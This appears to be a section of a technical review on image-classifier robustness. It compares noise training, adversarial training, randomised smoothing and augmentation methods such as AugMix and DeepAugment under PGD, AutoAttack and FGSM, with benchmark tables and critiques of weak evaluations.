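### Learning the worst noise distribution

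Gaussian noise is only one of many possible noise distributions. Rusak and colleagues trained a small neural network, the generator, to find the one that fools a given classifier most. Their method, adversarial noise training (ANT), has the objective

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(\theta,\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta),y)\big],\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\epsilon$$

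where θ stands for the classifier's weights, φ for the generator's weights, and p_φ for the distribution of the noise that the generator produces. The maximum is over distributions. In PGD adversarial training it is over the change δ itself, separately for each image.

The generator applies the same transformation to Gaussian noise at each pixel separately, so the resulting noise is independent across pixels. It has only 983 parameters, shared by all images, whereas a PGD attack can set 150,528 values separately for each 224×224 image. The generator's output is rescaled to a fixed L2 norm of 135, about the norm of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 after clipping.

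Training alternates between the classifier and the generator, starting from a pretrained ResNet-50. Half of each batch is clean, 30% has noise from the current generator, and 20% has noise from earlier generators so that the classifier stays accurate on that noise. Without the earlier generators, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 48.9% instead of 51.1%. Rusak and colleagues also replaced the generator with a fresh one three times per pass over the data, because a single generator can get stuck on one kind of noise.

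To measure tolerance to noise, they drew a random noise pattern for each test image and increased its strength until the network misclassified the image. The table gives the median L2 norm of the noise at that point. For the last column, they trained new generators against each finished classifier.

| Training (ResNet-50) | Clean accuracy (%) | Median length, Gaussian noise | Median length, learned noise |
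|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 39.0 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| ANT | 76.0 | 136.7 | 95.4 |

Learned noise fools the standard network at about 40% of the length required for Gaussian noise. A network trained with ANT tolerates six times as much learned noise as the standard network and three times as much as one trained with Gaussian noise, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

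### Noise training and ANT under attack

Rusak and colleagues then attacked the same kinds of network. They used PGD with 200 steps for L-infinity and DDN (decoupled direction and norm) for L2. DDN adjusts the length of the change to the image separately from its direction. The last two columns give robust accuracy in percent.

| Training (ResNet-50) | Clean accuracy | L2 0.12 | L-infinity 0.001 |
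|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| ANT | 75.7 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| Adversarial training | 60.5 | 58.1 | 58.5 |

Gaussian noise training raises accuracy by 8 points under L2 attacks and 10 under L-infinity attacks. Clean accuracy is the same as with standard training, so a weak baseline can't explain the gain. Increasing the attack steps from 100 to 200 made no significant difference, which suggests that the attacks had converged, though Rusak and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.

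The radii are very small. An L-infinity radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of 1/255, less than one step in an 8-bit image file, and the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255 is almost 16 times as large. Even at 0.001, the network trained with Gaussian noise lost 47 of its 75 points of accuracy, while the adversarially trained network lost 2. In Calian and colleagues' experiment, a standard ResNet-50 fell to 0.23% accuracy at 1/255. The noise-trained networks would probably also be close to zero at 4/255. Rusak and colleagues say they ran this experiment only to check that their training had not made the network easier to attack.

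Under attack, ANT improves on Gaussian noise training by only 1.1 points for L2 and 0.5 for L-infinity, even though it triples the tolerance to learned noise. This is probably because learned noise is much closer in length to random noise than to an attack. The median image needs learned noise of length 15.7 to fool the standard network. An attack of length 0.12 leaves that network with 41.1% accuracy, so a change of that length or less is enough to cause a mistake on more than half of the images. Compared with Gaussian noise, learning the distribution shortens the noise needed by a factor of 2.5, and choosing the change for each image shortens it by a factor of more than 300.

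The gains were larger on MNIST. Under an L-infinity attack of 0.1, accuracy was 55.8% with standard training, 73.6% with Gaussian noise and 76.3% with ANT. Under an L2 attack of 1.5, the corresponding figures were 73.2%, 89.2% and 90.4%. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which makes them much easier than photographs to separate from noise, so these gains are weak evidence about ImageNet.

### Adversarial training with a small radius

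Rusak and colleagues reported that adversarial training lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, argued that such results come from training with an unsuitable perturbation radius. Earlier studies had tested published models trained to resist much larger attacks.

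Kireev and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of perturbation radii, mostly using a single gradient step per image. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% with standard training, 82.7% with an L-infinity radius of 1/255 and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. With L2 attacks, the best radius was 0.1, compared with the usual 0.5.

| L2 radius in training | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
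|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) | 74.6 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Up to a radius of 0.1, training against stronger attacks also improves accuracy on corrupted images. Beyond that, clean accuracy falls, which lowers accuracy on corrupted images too. This fits the poor results that models trained against strong attacks get on corruption benchmarks. It also means that the best network for corruptions is quite different from the best one for attacks.

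The next table compares the tuned L2 network with two kinds of Gaussian noise training. One adds noise with σ = 0.05 to every training image, and the other adds noise with σ = 0.1 to half of them. The last two columns average the published per-corruption accuracies over the three noise types and over the other twelve corruptions.

| Training (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C (%) | Noise corruptions (%) | Other corruptions (%) |
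|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 80.1 |
| Noise on every image | 92.5 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 79.4 |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 89.8 | 83.9 |
| L2 adversarial training, radius 0.1 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.8 |

Adding noise to half the training images gives the best overall score, but its lead over adversarial training comes entirely from the noise corruptions, one of which is the noise used in training. The two methods are tied on the other twelve corruptions. Adding noise to every training image is slightly worse than standard training on those twelve.

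On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training helped much less. Accuracy on corrupted images was 47.5% with standard training, 48.4% with L2 adversarial training and 55.2% when training with noise on half the images, though the noise lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 83.8%.

All of these scores are for corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues also attacked some of the CIFAR-10 networks with APGD-CE, the first attack in AutoAttack, using 100 iterations and five restarts at L2 radii from 0.05 to 0.5. The network adversarially trained at radius 0.1 was substantially more robust than the standard one, as were two trained with other forms of adversarial training. This test left out the noise-trained networks, so the paper compares small-radius adversarial training with Gaussian noise only on corrupted images, where the two are about equally good on most corruptions.

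### Overfitting to one noise level

Adding noise to every image works much worse than adding it to half because the network adapts to the strength of the noise as well as to its type, which Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting. They measured the loss of the trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The network trained with σ = 0.05 on every image had its lowest loss at a noise level just below 0.05. Its loss was higher at other noise levels, including on clean images.

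In high dimensions the length of a Gaussian noise vector hardly varies. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.05 it is nearly always close to 2.8, so training on such noise uses images from a thin shell around each photograph and almost none from inside it. Low loss on the shell doesn't guarantee low loss inside, and attacks with the usual L2 radius of 0.5 stay well inside. Adversarial training at radius 0.1 searches within that distance of each photograph, and Kireev and colleagues found no σ-overfitting in networks trained this way.

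Mixing in clean images also gives the network examples at the centre of the shell. This largely fixed the problem on CIFAR-10 but only partly on ImageNet-100, where the network trained with noise on half the images had a loss at σ = 0.2 about 1.6 times its loss at σ = 0.45. Over part of the range, then, its loss rose as the noise decreased. With noise on every image, the best setting Kireev and colleagues found was σ = 0.001, the smallest they tried, and it still lowered accuracy on corrupted images.

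Ford and colleagues varied the noise level from image to image, while Rusak and colleagues left half of each batch clean. The two studies therefore found gains under attack from different kinds of noise training, and neither used the kind most prone to σ-overfitting.

### Combining noise or small attacks with augmentation

Kireev and colleagues also developed relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT). LPIPS measures how different two images look, based on the activations of a neural network. RLAT uses one gradient step to perturb the input pixels and the classifier's activations at several layers. Training on CIFAR-10 takes 1.8 hours with RLAT, compared with 0.8 hours for standard training.

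Adding RLAT to random augmentation improves accuracy on corrupted images. It raised CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 85.3% to 87.8% for DeepAugment and from 88.6% to 89.6% for AugMix with its Jensen-Shannon loss. On ImageNet-100, it raised accuracy on corrupted images from 53.7% to 54.3% for stylized training and from 57.7% to 58.3% for ANT. These gains from a small worst-case search suggest that random changes leave some sensitivities in place. The attack experiments tested RLAT only on its own, so the adversarial robustness of these combinations is unknown.

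In *NoisyMix*, Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022) added noise to both the input and the network's internal features, along with other augmentation. They report better results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-P, the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10-P. None of these test sets contains changes computed to fool the network being tested, so good scores on them don't establish robustness to PGD or AutoAttack.

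### Randomised smoothing

Gaussian noise does give a proven defence against L2 attacks if the classifier also uses noise when it makes a prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, the base network, and define a smoothed classifier g:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

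In words, g makes many noisy copies of the image, runs the base network on each, and returns the class that wins the most votes. Suppose the winning class has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B. Then no change with an L2 length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the winner. R is the certified radius. With two classes, or with the cautious assumption that all remaining votes go to one rival, p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

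This is the same expression as in the half-space formula, and the proof shows why. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all base networks that give the winning class probability p_A before the move, the one that loses the most votes is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. After the move it still gives that class a probability of

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

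which stays above one half as long as the length of δ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other base network keeps at least as many votes. For a neural network run once, the half-space formula is an approximation that can fail badly on some images. For the vote, it is a guaranteed minimum.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to count how often it occurs, then take a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies at σ = 0.25 get the same class, the lower bound is about 0.989, Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, and the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at this noise level. Certifying larger radii requires stronger noise, which lowers accuracy.

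The table gives their ResNet-50 results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

| Best σ | L2 radius | Accuracy of the vote without an attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67 | 49 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57 | 37 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57 | 19 |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44 | 12 |

Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images, so each figure could be off by around four points. But a stronger attack can't lower certified accuracy the way it can lower accuracy under PGD, apart from the small chance that the vote count was misleading.

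The base network in these experiments was trained with Gaussian noise, because the vote is only useful if the network classifies noisy copies correctly. Rusak and colleagues cite this work as showing that Gaussian noise augmentation is a provable defence, which is misleading because the proof applies only to the vote. The theorem assumes nothing about the base network except its vote shares, so the network could still misclassify the original photograph or a tiny region right next to it. Random noise almost never lands in such a region, so the vote is unaffected, but an attacker can aim for it when the base network is run only once.

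On ImageNet, Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50, run once per image, kept at most 49.0% accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.12. The vote over noisy copies of each image has a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, about four times as large. The comparison is rough because the two networks were trained on different noise.

Voting takes a lot of computation, and certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, and with 100 of them it took 0.15 seconds and reached 65% accuracy. The classifier abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can therefore make it abstain by altering an image so that the vote is nearly even.

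The guarantee is also much weaker for L-infinity attacks on large images. Certified accuracy is 12% at an L2 radius of 3.0, and on a 224×224 photograph even that radius covers every L-infinity change only up to about 2/255.

Later work added adversarial training to Gaussian smoothing. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes one such method, which achieved the largest certified L2 radii of its time. It also covers a series of negative results on what smoothing can do.

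## Surveys of published models, including Stylized-ImageNet

Most of the experiments so far involved training networks and then attacking them. It takes less computation to download networks that other researchers have released, known as checkpoints, and run the same test on all of them. Surveys of this kind can cover methods that the controlled experiments mostly left out, especially Stylized-ImageNet, but the networks differ in much more than their augmentation.

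### Forty-eight ResNet-50 networks under one attack

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compares 48 ResNet-50 networks trained on no data beyond ImageNet. They include AugMix, DeepAugment, three networks trained on stylised images, a family of adversarially trained networks, and networks with newer training recipes but no special protection. Gavrikov and Keuper ran every test on the same system with the same image preprocessing because they had found that some published scores came from inconsistent pipelines.

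Their attack was PGD with 40 steps at an L-infinity radius of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual ImageNet radius. They chose this small radius because networks without adversarial training are easy to fool at larger ones. The table gives percentages for some of the networks. The last column is the share of images classified correctly without the attack that each network still gets right under attack.

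| Training (ResNet-50) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 0.5/255 | Share of correct images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.15 | 18.39 | 24 |
| Stylized images only | 60.18 | 12.33 | 20 |
| Stylized plus original images | 74.59 | 22.47 | 30 |
| The same, then fine-tuned on originals | 76.72 | 21.23 | 28 |
| AugMix | 77.53 | 30.96 | 40 |
| DeepAugment | 76.65 | 32.51 | 42 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.80 | 40.40 | 53 |
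| Noise training | 67.22 | 48.27 | 72 |
| NoisyMix | 77.05 | 50.70 | 66 |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity 1/255 | 72.04 | 66.39 | 92 |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity 4/255 | 63.87 | 61.22 | 96 |

Under attack, AugMix gains 12.6 points over standard training, DeepAugment 14.1, and the two together 22.0. Clean accuracy explains little of this, since on clean images AugMix is only 1.4 points ahead of the standard network and DeepAugment is half a point ahead.

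A network in the collection that was adversarially trained at an L2 radius of only 0.01 has 30.56% accuracy under the same attack, level with AugMix. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224×224 photograph, moves each pixel value by less than a hundredth of 1/255.

Among the augmentation methods, the two that add noise do best. NoisyMix, which Erichson and colleagues made by combining noise with other augmentation, keeps 50.70% accuracy under attack with no loss of clean accuracy. Their own tests on corrupted and redrawn images did not include attacks. The other noise-trained network, by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, keeps nearly as much accuracy under attack but loses nine points of clean accuracy.

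In these results, accuracy on corrupted images is a poor predictor of accuracy under attack. NoisyMix and PRIME, another augmentation method, have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C (54.23% and 55.27%), but their accuracy under attack differs by about 20 points (50.70% and 30.82%). PixMix is more accurate than AugMix on ImageNet-C (52.99% against 50.77%) but less accurate under attack (23.02% against 30.96%). In the PixMix experiments on CIFAR-10 described earlier, however, PixMix was more accurate than AugMix under attack.

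Gavrikov and Keuper used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how similarly different tests ranked all 48 networks. Most of the tests gave similar rankings, except PGD and a test on stylised images.

### How strong the attack was

Gavrikov and Keuper set PGD's step size to 2/255, four times the attack radius of 0.5/255. For example, the attack may move a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale anywhere between 99.5 and 100.5. A step of 2 from any point in that range lands outside it, and projection brings the value back to exactly 99.5 or 100.5. PGD therefore tries almost only images in which every pixel value has moved by the full amount, and it can jump back and forth between two such images without making progress.

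A comparison with Rusak and colleagues' results suggests that Gavrikov and Keuper's 40-step attack missed many mistakes that a better one would have found. Rusak and colleagues' 200-step attack left a standard ResNet-50 with 18.1% accuracy at a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255. Gavrikov and Keuper's standard ResNet-50 kept 18.39% at nearly twice that radius, even though a network's true accuracy can only fall as the radius grows. The two networks have similar clean accuracy (75.2% and 76.15%), but they may differ in some other way that explains the gap.

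The accuracies in the table are therefore upper bounds, probably loose ones. A stronger attack could well change the order of networks that are a few points apart. It is unlikely to close the gap between adversarially trained networks and the others, since the adversarially trained network that Rusak and colleagues attacked lost only two points at the radius they used.

### Stylised training and shape bias

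Stylised training and adversarial training both increase a network's shape bias, the share of its answers that follow shape over texture. Gavrikov and Keuper measured a shape bias of 0.21 for the standard network and 0.72 for the one adversarially trained at 8/255. If adversarially trained networks were robust because they rely on shape, training on stylised images would give the same protection with less computation.

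The three stylised networks give little support to that idea. Of all 48 networks, the one trained on stylised images alone has the highest shape bias (0.81) and the lowest accuracy under attack (12.33%). This is partly because it misclassifies 40% of clean images. But even among the images it gets right, it classifies a smaller share correctly under attack than a network with standard training does.

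Adding the original photographs to the training set raises accuracy under attack to 22.47%, four points above the standard network, with a shape bias of about a third. A further round of training on original photographs returns shape bias to roughly the standard level, but accuracy is still 21.23%, so shape bias probably didn't cause most of the small gain. In the PixMix experiments, stylised training had zero accuracy at 2/255, four times the radius used in these attacks.

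The adversarially trained networks also separate shape bias from robustness.

| Training (ResNet-50) | Shape bias | Accuracy under PGD, 0.5/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.21 | 18.39 |
| Adversarial, L2 radius 0.01 | 0.22 | 30.56 |
| Adversarial, L2 radius 0.05 | 0.24 | 46.86 |
| Adversarial, L2 radius 0.25 | 0.34 | 61.23 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 2/255 | 0.54 | 65.25 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 8/255 | 0.72 | 52.57 |
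| Stylized images only | 0.81 | 12.33 |

Adversarial training at an L2 radius of 0.05 adds 28 points of accuracy under attack but hardly changes shape bias. At a radius of 0.25, shape bias is about the same as for the network trained on both stylised and original images, but accuracy under attack is almost three times as high. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack peaks at a shape bias of around 0.5 and then falls. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that shape bias may limit robustness, but add that the correlation may be spurious because every top performer had adversarial training. They found no significant correlation between shape bias and accuracy under attack among the networks without adversarial training.

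The best evidence for some benefit comes from three other networks in the collection, which Li and colleagues trained on pictures that combine the shape of one image with the texture of another. Accuracy under attack was 25.18% when the labels followed shape, 16.83% when they followed texture, and 25.99% when they followed both. Learning from shape labels seems to help here, by about seven points over the standard network, which is about half of AugMix's gain.

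It makes sense that reliance on shape offers little protection against adversarial attack. A network computes shape from pixel values, and stylised training changes those values by large amounts across the whole image, so the network never trains on small, coordinated changes. It can learn to ignore brushstrokes and still have a decision boundary very close to every image.

Retaining accuracy on low-frequency images similarly doesn't guarantee robustness to attack. Gavrikov and Keuper filtered the test images to keep only the lowest frequencies, and divided each network's accuracy on them by its clean accuracy. The ratio was 0.63 for the standard network and at most 0.78 for the adversarially trained ones. DeepAugment with AugMix had the highest ratio, 0.84, but its accuracy under attack was still more than ten points below that of most of the adversarially trained networks.

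Across all 48 networks, a higher ratio was associated with higher accuracy under attack. Gavrikov and Keuper's explanation is that attacks on ImageNet tend to use high frequencies, but Maiya and colleagues dispute that attacks do this.

### What differs between checkpoints besides the augmentation

According to Gavrikov and Keuper, the adversarially trained networks in the survey share all their training settings except those of the attack. Differences among them are therefore due to the attack used in training, apart from chance variation between single training runs. The baseline for these networks, trained with an attack radius of zero, has 18.88% accuracy under attack.

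The augmentation checkpoints have no such baseline. Each comes from a different research group with its own training schedule, and the survey has one copy of most of them. The released AugMix network trained for 180 passes over the data instead of the usual 90, while DeepAugment makes fewer passes over three times as many images.

Training length alone may not matter much, but the whole recipe matters a great deal. Gavrikov and Keuper found that PixMix had 22.28% accuracy under attack after 90 passes through the training data and 23.02% after 180. A newer ResNet-50 from the torchvision library, whose recipe combines longer training with label smoothing, weight averaging and the blending of training images, has 39.90% accuracy under attack. That is 21.5 points above the original recipe and higher than either AugMix or DeepAugment alone, although the newer recipe was not designed to resist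 attacks.

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) measured the individual effects of some of these ingredients by training networks with and without each one, keeping everything else fixed. Weight averaging, which keeps a running average of a network's weights during training, raised one network's robustness at 0.5/255 from 19.6% to 24.2%. Changing the optimiser, the rule for updating the weights, raised a small mobile network's robustness under PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the right class, also helped in most cases. Ordinary choices like these can raise robustness by as much as several of the gains in the survey.

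AugMix also does less well in controlled experiments on ImageNet. In the shared-recipe experiment by Calian and colleagues, it was about two points less accurate than standard training at an L2 radius of 0.5, whereas in the survey it was 12.6 points more accurate. The survey's L-infinity radius of 0.5/255 is comparable, since a change of that size on a full-size photograph has an L2 length of up to 0.76. The released network's longer training schedule could explain some of the difference, as could the survey's overlarge attack steps and the Jensen-Shannon loss, which Calian and colleagues may have left out.

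Tang and colleagues also tested AugMix on six architectures, along with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. They report that data augmentation lowered worst-case attack robustness in most cases. Their worst-case measure is stricter than accuracy under PGD because an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in a set that includes AutoAttack and attacks in other norms.

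One of those norms is L1, the sum of all the changes to the pixel values. Their smallest L1 radius is 100, enough to turn 100 pixel values from fully dark to fully bright. AugMix could help against small changes spread over a whole picture and still fail against large changes to a few pixels.

Their conclusion covers AugMix and Mixup together, so it doesn't show how AugMix did by itself. Their version of AugMix also seems weaker than the released one. It raised their ImageNet-C score for ResNet-50 by only 2.9 points, from 41.4 to 44.3, whereas the released network's mCE is about 11 points better than that of a network with standard training.

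A comparison of two vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, shows the trade-off more directly. Tang and colleagues trained one with their plain recipe and the other with the heavy augmentation usual for such networks. The heavily augmented network scored 41.5 on ImageNet-C, against 30.0 for the plain one, and was 8.5 points more accurate on clean images. But its worst-case robustness at the smallest radii was lower, at 18.7% against 22.3%.

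Out-of-distribution detection, which means flagging images that belong to none of the classes a network was trained on, also varies with the training recipe. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested it on 56 ResNet-50 checkpoints. The study did not measure accuracy under attack, so it adds no evidence on adversarial robustness.

These surveys show that clean accuracy can be a misleading summary of a network. Across 21 detection methods, detection improved with clean accuracy up to the level of the standard network, then declined slightly as newer training recipes raised accuracy further.

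### Benchmarks that keep the two kinds of robustness apart

Most benchmarks test augmentation methods and adversarial defences separately, so few show how models trained with augmentation fare under attack. RobustBench, maintained by Croce and colleagues, ranks networks on separate leaderboards for L-infinity attacks, L2 attacks and common corruptions, so a method can lead the corruption leaderboard without anyone having attacked it.

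EasyRobust, the toolkit by Mao and colleagues, also evaluates methods meant for adversarial robustness separately. It tests them with AutoAttack at 4/255 on 5,000 ImageNet images, where an adversarially trained ResNet-101 has 41.04% accuracy and Swin-B, a transformer, has 47.42%. It scores AugMix, DeepAugment and stylised training on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and similar test sets instead.

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* presents ARES-Bench, which tests the same 55 ImageNet networks on ten sets of natural or altered images and against eight adversarial attacks. The networks differ in architecture and in whether they had standard training, pre-training on more data, self-supervised learning or adversarial training. None of them represents training with AugMix, DeepAugment, stylised images or Gaussian noise.

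Keeping the corruption and adversarial rankings separate is practical. At 4/255, the four augmentation methods would probably all score close to zero under attack, so ranking them would not be very informative. But a reader who sees AugMix near the top of a corruption ranking cannot tell from it how AugMix does under attack.

*A Comprehensive Study* shows that random augmentation can help adversarial training itself. After plain adversarial training, the transformer Swin-S had 48.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Adding RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image operations, raised this to 49.7%, and adding Mixup as well raised it to 54.9%. Adversarial training easily overfits to particular attack patterns, and more varied images reduce that overfitting. Random changes help here because the training already includes a search for the worst change to each image.

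### Adversarially trained networks on natural changes

The surveys also show how adversarial training affects accuracy on images not designed to fool the network. As noted earlier, it helps a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R and hurts it on ImageNet-C. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* reports results on more test sets for the same pair of networks. The ImageNet-C row shows 100 minus mCE, so higher is better in every row.

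| Test set | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet images | 75.9 | 66.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 23.3 | 15.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.4 | 40.3 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 7.4 | 13.2 |
| Hand-drawn sketches | 23.0 | 21.8 |
| Objects in unusual positions and settings (ObjectNet) | 17.9 | 9.1 |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on the two test sets that change an object's texture, one made of paintings and cartoons and the other of repainted photographs. These gains came despite a loss of almost ten points on clean images, and they are consistent with the rise in shape bias. Accuracy fell by half on ObjectNet, which tests unusual viewpoints and backgrounds.

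The training radius matters here, as it did in the experiments of Kireev and colleagues. In the family of models that Gavrikov and Keuper tested, ImageNet-R accuracy rose from 36.16% with standard training to a peak of 40.96% at an L-infinity radius of 1/255, then fell to 34.84% at 8/255. The network trained at 1/255 was about as accurate on ImageNet-R as AugMix (41.03%) and slightly less accurate than the network trained on stylised and original images (41.55%), but it was far more accurate than either under attack.

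On ImageNet-C, the best adversarially trained network, trained at an L2 radius of 0.03, scored 42.13%, compared with 41.12% for the standard network, 50.77% for AugMix and 54.40% for DeepAugment. Small-radius adversarial training can match the augmentation methods on redrawn ImageNet images but falls well short of them on corrupted ones.

Tang and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Its clean accuracy rose from 66.7% to 70.0% and its ImageNet-C score from 30.0 to 42.3. In contrast, the same mixture lowered the clean accuracy of convolutional networks such as ResNet-50.

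*A Comprehensive Study* also found that adversarial training lowered most architectures' accuracy on natural changes, with ViT the exception. It conjectures that the attacked images act as extra data augmentation, which makes up for ViT having fewer built-in assumptions about images. The ImageNet-C losses in the table above are for a ResNet-50 and do not carry over to every kind of network.

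## Results from one-step and transferred attacks

Some papers report much more adversarial robustness from augmentation than the PGD and AutoAttack results above show. Many of the high figures come from FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. Others come from attacks computed on one network and tested on another.

*AugRmixAT* reports that an AugMix network on CIFAR-10 kept 53.38% accuracy under FGSM, but only 0.23% under 20-step PGD and 0.09% under a 20-step attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the network's raw output scores. FGSM results alone could therefore make AugMix look like a fairly good defence.

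### Why a single step misses mistakes

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the clean picture, and then moves every pixel value by the whole radius. This relies on a straight-line approximation of the loss:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$$

FGSM picks the change δ that maximizes the right-hand side. If the approximation held everywhere within the radius, more steps would not strengthen the attack. It is accurate very close to the original image, but a neural network's loss can curve a lot before the change reaches 8/255.

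Suppose that only one pixel value matters and that the attacker may raise or lower it by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. Let t be the change, and let the network's margin, the score of the right class minus the best wrong score, be

$$m(t)=1-0.5\,t+0.05\,t^2$$

The network is right while the margin m is positive. At t = 0 the margin falls as t grows, so FGSM raises the pixel value by the full 8, where the margin is 0.2 and the picture counts as correctly classified. PGD with a step size of 2 also has a margin of 0.2 after its first step, but after its second, at t = 4, the margin is −0.2 and the network is wrong. FGSM skips the whole range of t where the network is wrong, from about 2.8 to 7.2.

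An image has thousands of pixel values, and the best direction in which to change them can shift during an attack. PGD recomputes this direction after each step, while FGSM computes it only once. Gradients that round to zero can stall PGD, but they hurt FGSM more because it returns the image unchanged, while PGD can start again from a random point.

### FGSM results for AugMix and image mixing

*Puzzle Mix* (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) has the most detailed FGSM comparison that includes AugMix. Like Mixup, its method combines two training images and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle of one image onto the other, while Puzzle Mix uses the network's gradients to keep the most important regions of both.

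The table gives accuracy in percent, converted from their error rates. The FGSM radius is 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on Tiny ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet 28-10, clean | Same network, FGSM | CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18, FGSM | Tiny ImageNet, PreAct ResNet-18, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.86 | 36.08 | 11.11 | 8.15 |
| Mixup | 81.73 | 43.40 | 29.91 | 11.32 |
| CutMix | 82.50 | 20.66 | 13.62 | 12.81 |
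| AugMix | 79.56 | 44.41 | 23.01 | 10.00 |
| Puzzle Mix | 84.05 | 36.29 | 20.53 | 7.48 |
| Puzzle Mix with attacked images | 83.99 | 52.82 | 42.89 | 17.93 |

AugMix gains 8 and 12 points on CIFAR-100 and about 2 on Tiny ImageNet. But the standard Wide ResNet has 36% accuracy at 8/255, which is hard to believe. In *AugRmixAT*, standard and AugMix Wide ResNets both kept less than 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under 20-step PGD at nearly the same radius. CutMix loses 15 points on one network and gains 2.5 on the other, which also suggests that FGSM measures something other than the distance to the nearest mistake.

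Only the last row involves adversarial examples in training. Each training image had a 10% chance of receiving a one-step attack with a radius of 10/255. Kim and colleagues found that this Wide ResNet's accuracy was 52.82% under FGSM but 9.82% under seven-step PGD. A variant that always applied the training attack at full strength had higher accuracy under FGSM (56.84%) but lower accuracy under PGD (8.81%), so choosing between the two by FGSM accuracy would favor the model that is weaker against PGD.

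They also compared the mixing methods under PGD at 4/255, and Puzzle Mix was the most robust. However, the Puzzle Mix version they tested was trained on attacked images and the other methods were not, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of mixing.

Other papers disagree about the size of the FGSM gains. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) calls the evidence inconclusive, because blending methods such as Mixup and AugMix do best on CIFAR-100 and a patch-based method does best on ImageNet. It also quotes an FGSM error of 59.3% for Mixup on a PreAct ResNet-18, for which Kim and colleagues measured 70.09%. In *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (2024), AugMix lowered the average FGSM error on CIFAR-100 by only 0.27% compared with standard training, at a radius of 0.03 (about 7.7/255).

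### The FGSM figures in DiffuseMix

In *DiffuseMix*, Islam, Zaheer and colleagues (2024) train classifiers on photographs partly redrawn by an image generator, for instance as a snowy scene or a crayon sketch, and blended with a fractal. For a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, they report an FGSM error of 43.33% with AugMix, 23.67% with standard training and 17.38% with DiffuseMix. These figures would make AugMix much worse than no augmentation and DiffuseMix almost immune to the attack.

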